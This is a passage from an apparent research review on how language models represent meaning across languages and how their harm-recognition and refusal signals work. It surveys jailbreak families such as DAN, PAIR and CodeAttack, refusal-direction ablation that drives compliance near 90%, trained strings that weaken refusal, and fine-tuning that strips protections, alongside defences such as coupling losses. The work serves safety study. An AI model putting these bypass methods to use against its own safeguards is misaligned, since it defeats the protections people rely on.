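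Wu and colleagues tested whether the similarity affects the model's answers or is only a by-product of training. They took the difference between Llama 3's vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as a vector from Spanish or Chinese words did, with little loss of fluency.

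For arithmetic, the researchers used English number words to change the activations at the plus sign in sums such as "4=1+", so that the model would write 2 instead of 3. At the best intervention strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to correct the total in more than 90% of 846 sums. In Python, a vector made from the English words "start" and "end" changed as many as 67% of 159 one-argument calls to the function "range" into two-argument calls. Later layers evidently use the contents of the shared space, whatever form the input took. However, digits and Python are common in training data, so these results do not show that a model maps Base64 into the same space.

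Another test shows that the space represents more than which words are present. Wu and colleagues compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that states who sold what to whom. Swapping the two names in the notation changed its meaning but not its words, and the vectors for the sentence and the notation became less similar. BLOOM, the weakest of the models, did little better than chance on this test.

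### Shared features in Claude and in small models

Similarity between whole vectors does not show which parts two languages share. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, broke the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, units that are each active on only a small range of inputs, such as mentions of size. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce what the model's MLPs compute. At layer ℓ it calculates

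zℓ = ReLU(Wℓ hℓ + bℓ)

where hℓ is the input to that layer's MLP, Wℓ and bℓ are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of zℓ is the activation of one feature. The features of a layer then help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the researchers could trace which features influenced one another and the answer.

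They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were among the most influential in all three, so the model did not process the three languages identically, even on this simple question.

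Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing "small" with "hot" also worked in every language, and so did switching the output language while keeping the question. A model can therefore change the language of an answer without changing its meaning, at least in this case. The team had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal, though, and their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

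In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. But the features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

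Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a study revised in 2026, used the same method on models that they had trained themselves, which let them choose the mixture of languages. They scored each feature by how evenly it responded to English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is language l's share of the sequences on which the feature was active. A feature that responds to one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

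In 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern appeared when English made up 90% of the training data, when it made up 20%, and when a model was trained only on the other four languages. This is the clearest evidence against the strict English reading. A model trained mainly on English may still be biased towards it, but it does not need English to connect French with Chinese.

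### Where sharing weakens

Small models share less across languages. Lindsey and colleagues found less overlap in a smaller model than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the gap was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The 4-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained did not show the rise in the middle layers. Those models were trained on simple translated stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so depth may not be the only reason.

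How well a model handles a language also depends on how the tokeniser splits that language's words. Even a tokeniser designed to treat the five languages equally often broke Arabic words into small fragments, and the model's first layers, up to the third, had to reassemble words before processing meaning. Harrasse and colleagues link weaker performance outside English partly to this fragmentation and partly to weak groups of multilingual features in the middle layers and weak language-specific features in the layers near the end. Further training strengthened these features and the links between them.

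The total amount of training text in a language may matter more than its share of the data. German made up only 0.17% of Llama 2's training data, but that was 3.4 billion tokens. Low-resource languages have far less text, so models probably map them less reliably into the shared space. This would fit the high compliance rates in Yoruba, but it is an extrapolation, because none of these studies of shared representations covers Yoruba. Model size alone does not solve the problem either, since Llama 3.1 70B often gave unsafe answers in Telugu despite being much larger than most of the models in this section.

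### One circuit shared and one only partly shared

Languages also differ in grammar. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that models use for English and Chinese, in one task where the two languages work alike and in another where they do not. A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together carry out a task.

In the first task, each prompt named two people and then repeated one name as the giver of something. The model had to supply the other name as the recipient. A circuit previously found in English models does this in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model, used nearly the same heads for these steps in English and Chinese. Across heads, the frequency of activation in the two languages had a correlation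 of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English.

Two models trained separately, one on English and one on Chinese, also developed very similar circuits. Because these models had no components in common, similar circuits for two languages are not enough to show that a model shares components between them. The evidence for sharing is that a single model used the same attention heads for both languages.

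The second task was to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". In Chinese, the verb stays the same. Qwen2 0.5B used the same heads in both languages to select the right verb, but other heads, which favour past-tense forms, were often active only in English. When the researchers removed several of the last MLPs, the share of prompts where the model's top choice was the correct verb fell from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese.

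The experiment tested how a model produces a past-tense verb, which happens mostly in its last layers, where earlier studies also found language-specific processing. To refuse a past-tense request, a model has to read the verb and recognise what it refers to, and it may do that in a different part of the network. The result therefore doesn't establish that tense, unlike meaning, stays outside the shared space. Even in this experiment, the past-tense heads also promoted Chinese verbs with the particle 了, which often marks a completed action.

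### Grammar in the shared space

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for tense, number, gender and other grammatical concepts in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which write an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions:

x = b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero for most features), b is a constant, and ε is what the sum leaves out.

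For each concept in each of up to 23 languages, the researchers trained a linear probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its output. Up to about half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender, and others responded to the past tense in several languages. When the researchers ablated every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to guessing. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features still lowered it to 64%.

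A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one shared feature often switched the tense, gender or number of the translation, and usually left the other grammatical concepts unchanged. But for some concepts one feature was not enough, and the researchers often had to push activations far beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Tense is therefore at least partly a feature of the shared space, even though the mechanism that produces "walked" is specific to English.

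### Language and tense vary independently

If the shared space represents tense, a faithful translation should preserve it there. The boiled egg makes four combinations possible.

| | Present | Past |
|---|---|---|
| English | How do I boil an egg? | How did people boil eggs? |
| French | Comment faire bouillir un œuf ? | Comment faisait-on bouillir les œufs ? |

Moving down a column changes the language and preserves the time. Moving along a row does the reverse, although here it also changes who is boiling. As a rough approximation, one can write a request's middle-layer vector as a sum, x = c + t + l, in which c stands for the content, t for the tense and l for the language. If refusal depends on how far x lies along a direction r̂, the refusal signal is

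r̂ · x = r̂ · c + r̂ · t + r̂ · l

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the signal is above 3, and that a harmful request's content contributes 5. If French subtracts 0.5 and the past tense subtracts 3, the signal is 4.5 for the French request, which the model refuses, and 2 for the past-tense one, which it answers. This shows how both changes can alter the activations while only the past tense prevents refusal.

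The evidence for a shared space suggests that r̂ · l is small, at least for well-resourced languages, but does not prove it. It is even weaker evidence about r̂ · t, because Wu and colleagues compared translations with unrelated sentences, not with the same sentence in another tense. A past-tense version may lie as close to the original as a translation does, but even a small difference between the tenses could prevent refusal if it lay along r̂.

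The sum also implies that if the past tense defeats refusal through a feature that languages share, it should do so about as well in French as in English. If the weakness instead comes from how the model processes English verb forms, translating the request into Chinese, whose verbs do not change with tense, should restore much of the refusal.

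## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The sum in the boiled-egg example gives each request a single refusal signal. A low signal could mean that the model failed to recognise the request as harmful, or that it recognised the harm but did not refuse. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure a second signal along the harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the user's text.

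### Two token positions

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often without these tokens. This suggested that refusal forms at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the template, in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

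Because harm and refusal usually occur together, Zhao and colleagues used the model's mistakes to separate them. At each position they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused (c₁) and of harmless requests that it answered (c₀). They then scored the mistakes by how much closer they were to one average than to the other:

s(x) = cos(x, c₁) − cos(x, c₀)

| The model's mistake | Closer group at the end of the user's text | Closer group at the end of the template |
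|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Refusing a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the end of the user's text, but at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at neighbouring positions, the last token of the user's text was the only one where harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless requests it had refused were both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

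Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible reading of the second half of the result. Activations at the end of the template might also represent harm, but incorrectly for these requests, and this might cause the mistake. Grouping alone cannot rule this out, so they also changed the activations.

### Changing one signal at a time

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of a harmless request makes a model refuse it. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that the two directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. To show that the directions do different things, they used a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

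For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a harmful request, the model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by promoting words that express refusal. This weakens one half of the evidence, because if the direction promotes the word "No", an unchanged "No" about the cake does not show that the model still judged the request harmless. The other half is stronger, because a direction that only encoded refusal would not have produced "Certainly".

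That half has held up better in some models than in others. In a similar test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. But in a stricter test on Llama, which used a random direction of the same length for comparison, it reversed none and pushed answers towards "safe". The geometric separation was clearer, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

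Zhao and colleagues also scored jailbreak prompts that used added strings, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal score was low overall, but the harm score stayed high for some of these jailbreaks. They report that a classifier based on the harm score recognised 75% of the persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, whereas Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts, recognised 17.8%. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. In these cases the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refused the harmful ones.

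### Attacks on a plane

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots each prompt's harm signal against its refusal signal for three families of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It computes the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text and the refusal direction at the end of the template, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

The attacks were DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character; PAIR, in which a second model rewords the request until it works; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task. Chua and colleagues plotted only successful prompts. They also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed from answers instead of prompts. The results for layer 27 of Llama were as follows.

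| Prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmful, undisguised | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless | Close to harmless | Moderate |

The DAN jailbreak fits Zhao and colleagues' finding, because the model recognises the harm but its refusal is suppressed. CodeAttack prompts produce almost the same harm and refusal signals as harmless prompts until the model begins to answer. If the signals rise during the answer, they usually do so too late to stop it.

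PAIR is harder to explain because the model answered these prompts despite a high refusal signal. Chua and colleagues suggest that the reworded requests resemble educational or safety-related text, which would explain the negative harm signal but not why the model failed to refuse. Qwen also answered PAIR prompts, which had moderate to high values on both axes. Either refusal requires a higher refusal signal than these prompts produced, or it depends on something that neither axis measures.

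In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the later layers, so measuring both only in the middle of the network could hide the difference between them. In Qwen, their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

### Training both signals to rise

If some attacks succeed because harm no longer leads to refusal, training the two signals to rise together should help. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned both models with an extra loss. For a harmful prompt it is

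loss = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

Here h and r are the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and the target m is 0.5. For example, suppose a prompt has h = 0.6 and r = 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, h) + max(0, r), which pushes both signals down to zero. A matching loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. The training also included ordinary refusal examples and a term that kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

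The paper's appendix shows that its "attack success rates" are rescaled average scores, not shares of successful attacks. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers rescaled the average so that 0 means every answer was a refusal and 1 means every answer complied fully. A result of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers complied fully and the rest were refusals, or that every answer scored 2, the score for warnings and general information. The table gives these scores for Llama 3.1 8B. PAP rewrites requests persuasively, and DeepInception hides them in layers of fiction.

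| Test | Original model | Refusal examples only | With coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| PAP | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| Average of the four attacks | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Share of harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Coupling gave a better average than refusal examples alone. On Qwen, coupling lowered the average from 0.632 to 0.133. It also reduced over-refusal, whereas the examples increased it. General ability hardly changed.

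The coupling loss accounts for only part of the improvement. Chua and colleagues also trained models with the refusal examples and the term for harmless prompts, but without coupling. On the three attacks in that comparison, Llama's average fell from 0.492 to 0.233 without coupling and to 0.120 with it, so about 70% of the improvement did not require coupling. For Qwen, the share was about half.

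The loss also has separate terms for the harm and refusal signals, so it trains both to be high on harmful prompts without necessarily making one cause the other. DAN prompts would have been the most direct test, because before training their harm signal was high and their refusal signal low. After training, they moved to the part of the plane where undisguised harmful requests lie, but the results table does not include DAN, so it is unknown how much more often the model refused them.

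CodeAttack prompts remained grouped with the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that coupling can strengthen a harm signal but not create one, and they suggest including such prompts when computing the directions. Someone with access to the weights could also remove the method's protection by fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples.

### Three points of failure

These results suggest that to refuse a harmful request, a model has to work out what the user is asking for, represent it as harmful, and turn that representation into a refusal. A change of surface form can interfere with any of these steps.

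| Point of failure | Can the model tell what the request asks for? | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not read the content | No | Low | Low |
| It reads the content but does not mark it as harmful | Yes | Low | Low |
| It marks the content as harmful but does not trigger refusal | Yes | High | Low |

Both signals are low in the first two rows, so they do not show whether the model failed to understand the request or understood it but did not mark it as harmful. Telling these cases apart takes a separate test of comprehension, such as asking the model to repeat the request in plain English. The model's answer can also show that it understood the request, though perhaps too late to affect the decision to refuse. With CodeAttack prompts, the harm signal stayed close to its level for harmless requests, yet the model wrote harmful answers, so it must have understood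 the requests at some stage.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, in connection with encoded prompts, that refusal rates cannot show whether a change has damaged a model's recognition of harm or only its use of that recognition, and that the two problems need opposite remedies. More or better safety data could help a model that does not recognise harm, but if the model recognises harm and still does not refuse, the link between recognition and refusal needs repair. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the problem in low-resource languages to a failure of this link.

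Behavioural tests can separate some of these failures without access to activations. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that respond to images and sound as well as text, and checked separately whether they understood what was harmful about each request. When asked about secretly recording someone, Gemini correctly identified the intent, the target and the loss of privacy, but still suggested places to hide a camera. Qwen2.5-Omni also gave a harmful answer, but it failed the questions about harm. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests whose harm the model had understood and 24.4% for the rest.

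Baichuan briefly refused the recording request but judged it harmless when asked. A model that refuses a request in a new surface form may therefore not have recognised the harm. It may be responding to a familiar word or to the unusual form itself.

Evidence about training makes the last point of failure plausible. Reblitz-Richardson compared published intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B and found that activations representing moral content had almost reached their final pretraining form before post-training began. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them once, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the earlier version, and later stages did not rotate them further. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so post-training had largely created it.

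*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions computed late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model, though much less effectively than directions computed after post-training. A model may therefore learn to recognise harm partly from varied pretraining text, and learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. If so, recognition should survive more changes of form than refusal does.

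### Why distance is the wrong measure

Languages also have distinct representations, so distinctness alone cannot explain why changing the tense defeats refusal. Distance cannot explain it either, as a small example with invented values shows. Suppose three numbers describe a request's activations, one each for language, harm and refusal. The model refuses if the refusal number is above 1.

| Request | Language | Harm | Refusal | Distance from English | Result |
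|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, present tense | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | Refuses |
| French, present tense | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | Refuses |
| English, past tense | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Answers |

The French request is more than three times as far from the original as the past-tense one, but the model refuses it. Cosine similarity gives the same order, with 0.64 between the English and French requests and 0.94 between the two tenses. The direction of the shift determines the outcome, because refusal depends on the axis along which the past tense moves the request but not on the one along which French moves it.

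In the example, the past-tense request still has a harm value of 2, so refusal fails at the last step. With values of (0, 0.5, 0.4), it would fail earlier, because the model would no longer mark the request as harmful. The distance from the original would then be about 1.9, still less than for French. Resetting the harm value to 2 could distinguish the two cases. It would restore refusal in the second if harm drives refusal, but would change nothing in the first, where the value is already 2. Adding 0.5 to the refusal value would be enough to restore refusal in the first case.

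The example assumes that translation into French leaves harm and refusal completely unchanged, which may not hold for real translations. It also assumes that refusal depends on a single number, which several experiments contradict.

### More than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that it is the only one. They trained a direction to control refusal with as few side effects as possible, rather than subtracting averages and choosing the best result. Directions found this way did less damage elsewhere, reducing the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA by 40% on average.

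The same method can search for several directions at once. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones, sets of directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at or above zero

where the b vectors are at right angles to one another and every direction in the cone has to control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

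Directions at right angles can still affect one another. If r and v are at right angles, ablating v does not immediately change how far an activation lies along r. But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs can change how far later activations lie along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with a new refusal direction and the standard one: ablating either weakened the other in later layers. The low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is therefore not evidence that they are independent. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes models refuse, which suggests that the two are linked.

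The researchers still found several refusal directions per model under a stricter criterion, which required that ablating one direction leave the others unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the standard direction. The researchers also trained strings to weaken one of the directions when added to a prompt, and with these strings the model answered 36% of harmful requests.

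Joad and colleagues computed one direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. They found that these kinds share a core of features, and that other features determine the style of a refusal. A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds removed 70 to 87% of refusals on a mixed test set in three models, while the direction from their main set of safety prompts removed at most 14%.

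Models also differ in what leads them to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements, copied part of the activations from one to the other, and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced. In OLMo-3, copying the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Copying sixteen directions for moral content reproduced only 24%, though it reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, and copying a single harmfulness direction reproduced 59%. A rewording that kept the harm signal but changed the moral framing might therefore weaken refusal more in Llama than in OLMo. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and OLMo rarely refused the test requests.

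In models that reason before they answer, the decision whether to refuse can change after the prompt ends. When Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Starting with the opposite argument made it answer six of ten requests it had consistently refused. The samples are small, but they suggest that signals measured at the end of the prompt are less informative about such models.

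Comparisons of tense, verse and encodings need care because a new form may weaken refusal along one direction while leaving the standard refusal direction unchanged. It may also introduce something unrelated to harm, such as an extra instruction to write in a certain style. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that neutral instructions alone can make models refuse harmful requests less often. A fair test of verse would compare it with an equally long and irrelevant instruction in prose. It would also restore the missing refusal signal to see whether the model refuses again, since a weaker signal could accompany a failure to refuse without causing it.

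## How far harm and refusal signals are shared across languages

A model can represent harmless sentences in a space shared across languages and still handle refusal separately in each language. For the second premise to explain why refusal transfers, the model must use the same internal signals to refuse a request in French as in English. The earliest evidence came from training a model only in English and measuring its behaviour in other languages. Later experiments took a direction from one language and removed or added it in another.

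### Preference training in English alone

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used direct preference optimisation to train six multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation to avoid and a non-toxic one to prefer. They then tested the models in 17 languages on prompts designed to draw out toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. The drop was probably smaller in Llama because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the larger models.

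Their explanation depends on how an MLP works. One can write its output as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, with aⱼ = g(kⱼ · x)

Here kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j responds to, g is a fixed non-linear function, aⱼ is how active the neuron is, and vⱼ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. If toxic text in several languages matches the same kⱼ, and vⱼ promotes toxic words in all of those languages, then suppressing the neuron in English also suppresses it in the others.

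To find such neurons, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for toxicity on English comments and picked the 100 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons whose v vectors were most similar to it. Of these, 36 were active while the model continued English prompts. Some of their v vectors promoted words on one theme, such as sex or political corruption, in several languages. The 36 neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages before the training, and less in all of them afterwards. Lowering their activations without any training reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

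If this account is right, English training should help most in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by sentence retrieval. They took the model's vector for a sentence in Spanish, for example, found the nearest vector among 200 English sentences, and counted a success if it belonged to the translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Romance and Germanic languages were highest on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, showed the smallest reductions. The correlation cannot separate the effect of shared representations from that of a shared alphabet and vocabulary, because the languages closest to English have all three.

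Avoiding toxic words also transfers more easily than refusal, because a model can do it by suppressing certain outputs, whereas to refuse it must judge what the user is asking for. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, in which training to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese.

### Taking the refusal direction from one language to another

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts by the usual difference of means, then ablated it at every layer while models responded to harmful requests in 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every language and in all four model families tested. Even Gemma 2 9B, which had refused reliably in 13 of the languages, answered most requests in those languages after ablation.

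To test whether this result was specific to English, the researchers repeated the experiment with directions from German, Chinese and Thai in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Ablating any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models had previously refused. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

Adding a direction had the opposite effect. Adding the English direction at one layer reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Yoruba was the main exception, as it had been for plain requests. Adding the English direction there reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

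The ablation results are more informative than the addition results, because adding a strong push towards refusal might override whatever mechanism a language normally uses. If German refusals had their own mechanism, removing the English direction should have left them mostly intact. For well-resourced languages, this is the best evidence that the second premise applies to refusal as well as to meaning in general.

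Refusal directions are also geometrically similar across languages. Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the difference of means in every other language at each layer. Cosine similarity was consistently high near the layers where they extracted the directions, around layer 12 in Llama, 15 to 19 in Qwen and 19 to 23 in Gemma.

### The same direction with a weaker signal

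If the direction is the same everywhere, the models should not fail so much more often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for a single request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from requests of its own kind and b its average distance from requests of the other kind. A request with a = 2 and b = 4 scores 0.5. An average near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. The table sets their scores beside the compliance rates for plain requests.

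| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Compliance | Qwen2.5 7B: separation | Compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

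Gemma fits the explanation, with compliance rising at every step as separation falls. Llama and Qwen don't fit it, because in both models Yoruba has the best separation after English and by far the highest compliance. In Llama, German has less than half of English's separation, yet the model refuses almost as reliably in German as in English.

Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba scores to compact clusters that lie close together. This is possible because the silhouette score is a ratio. Halving every distance would leave the score unchanged but halve the signal along the refusal direction. The score also counts distance in every direction equally, so two clusters can score well because they differ in something that has no effect on refusal.

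Another of their tests bears more directly on the strength of the signal. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones that the models refused. The researchers subtracted the average difference between answered and refused harmful requests from the answered ones. The models then refused at least 75% of these requests in each of the six languages tested, which did not include Yoruba.

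The way they extracted the directions also limits what the similarity between languages can show. Before averaging, they gave each harmful prompt a refusal score,

score = log P − log (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the reply begins with a token typical of refusals in that language, such as "I" in English. They dropped every harmful prompt with a score below zero, meaning one for which P was under a half, so that the averages would reflect refusal. The resulting directions therefore describe only requests that the model was already inclined to refuse. They show that a model which refuses in Thai does so along much the same direction as in English, but not that harmful requests in Thai usually activate it.

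A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse far less often in one of them. In an invented example, a model refuses when the signal along its refusal direction is above 3. Harmful requests average 5 in English and 2 in a second language, while harmless requests average 0 in both. The difference between harmful and harmless requests points the same way in both languages, so the cosine similarity is 1. But the model would answer most harmful requests in the second language, because their average is below the threshold. Ablating the English direction would stop the few refusals that occur in that language, and adding 2 along it would restore many of the missing ones.

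### Languages whose own directions fail

The directions Wang and colleagues extracted from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their set, so it could have been a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows compliance with harmful requests in each language after ablating a direction extracted from each of the others.

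| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already answered most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so compliance there had little room to rise. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible:

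Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the English direction removed about four fifths of the remaining refusals in Bashkir ((0.977 − 0.879) / 0.121 = 0.81). Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English (0.01) and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

Ivanova concludes that directions from poorly protected languages do not reliably control refusal in any language. But the Tajik direction, scored by the same formula, gets zero in Tajik, 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian, so it evidently captured part of the refusal mechanism. When a model refuses only about one harmful request in ten, there are few examples for computing a refusal direction, so noise may explain much of the failure.

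At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction was closer to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was closest to it at layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at one fixed layer can therefore miss a signal that they share at different depths. Separation, measured by silhouette score, also followed compliance more closely than in the smaller Qwen model. The scores were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

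Adding the English direction reduced compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but compliance fell only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. These results come from one model and machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident about the Bashkir ones.

In the invented example above, two languages shared a direction but differed in the size of the signal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, use a measure that covers both. If r(en) is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, and r(L) the same difference in language L, the share of the English signal that L retains is

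retained = (r(en) · r(L)) / (r(en) · r(en)) = cos(r(en), r(L)) × ‖r(L)‖ / ‖r(en)‖

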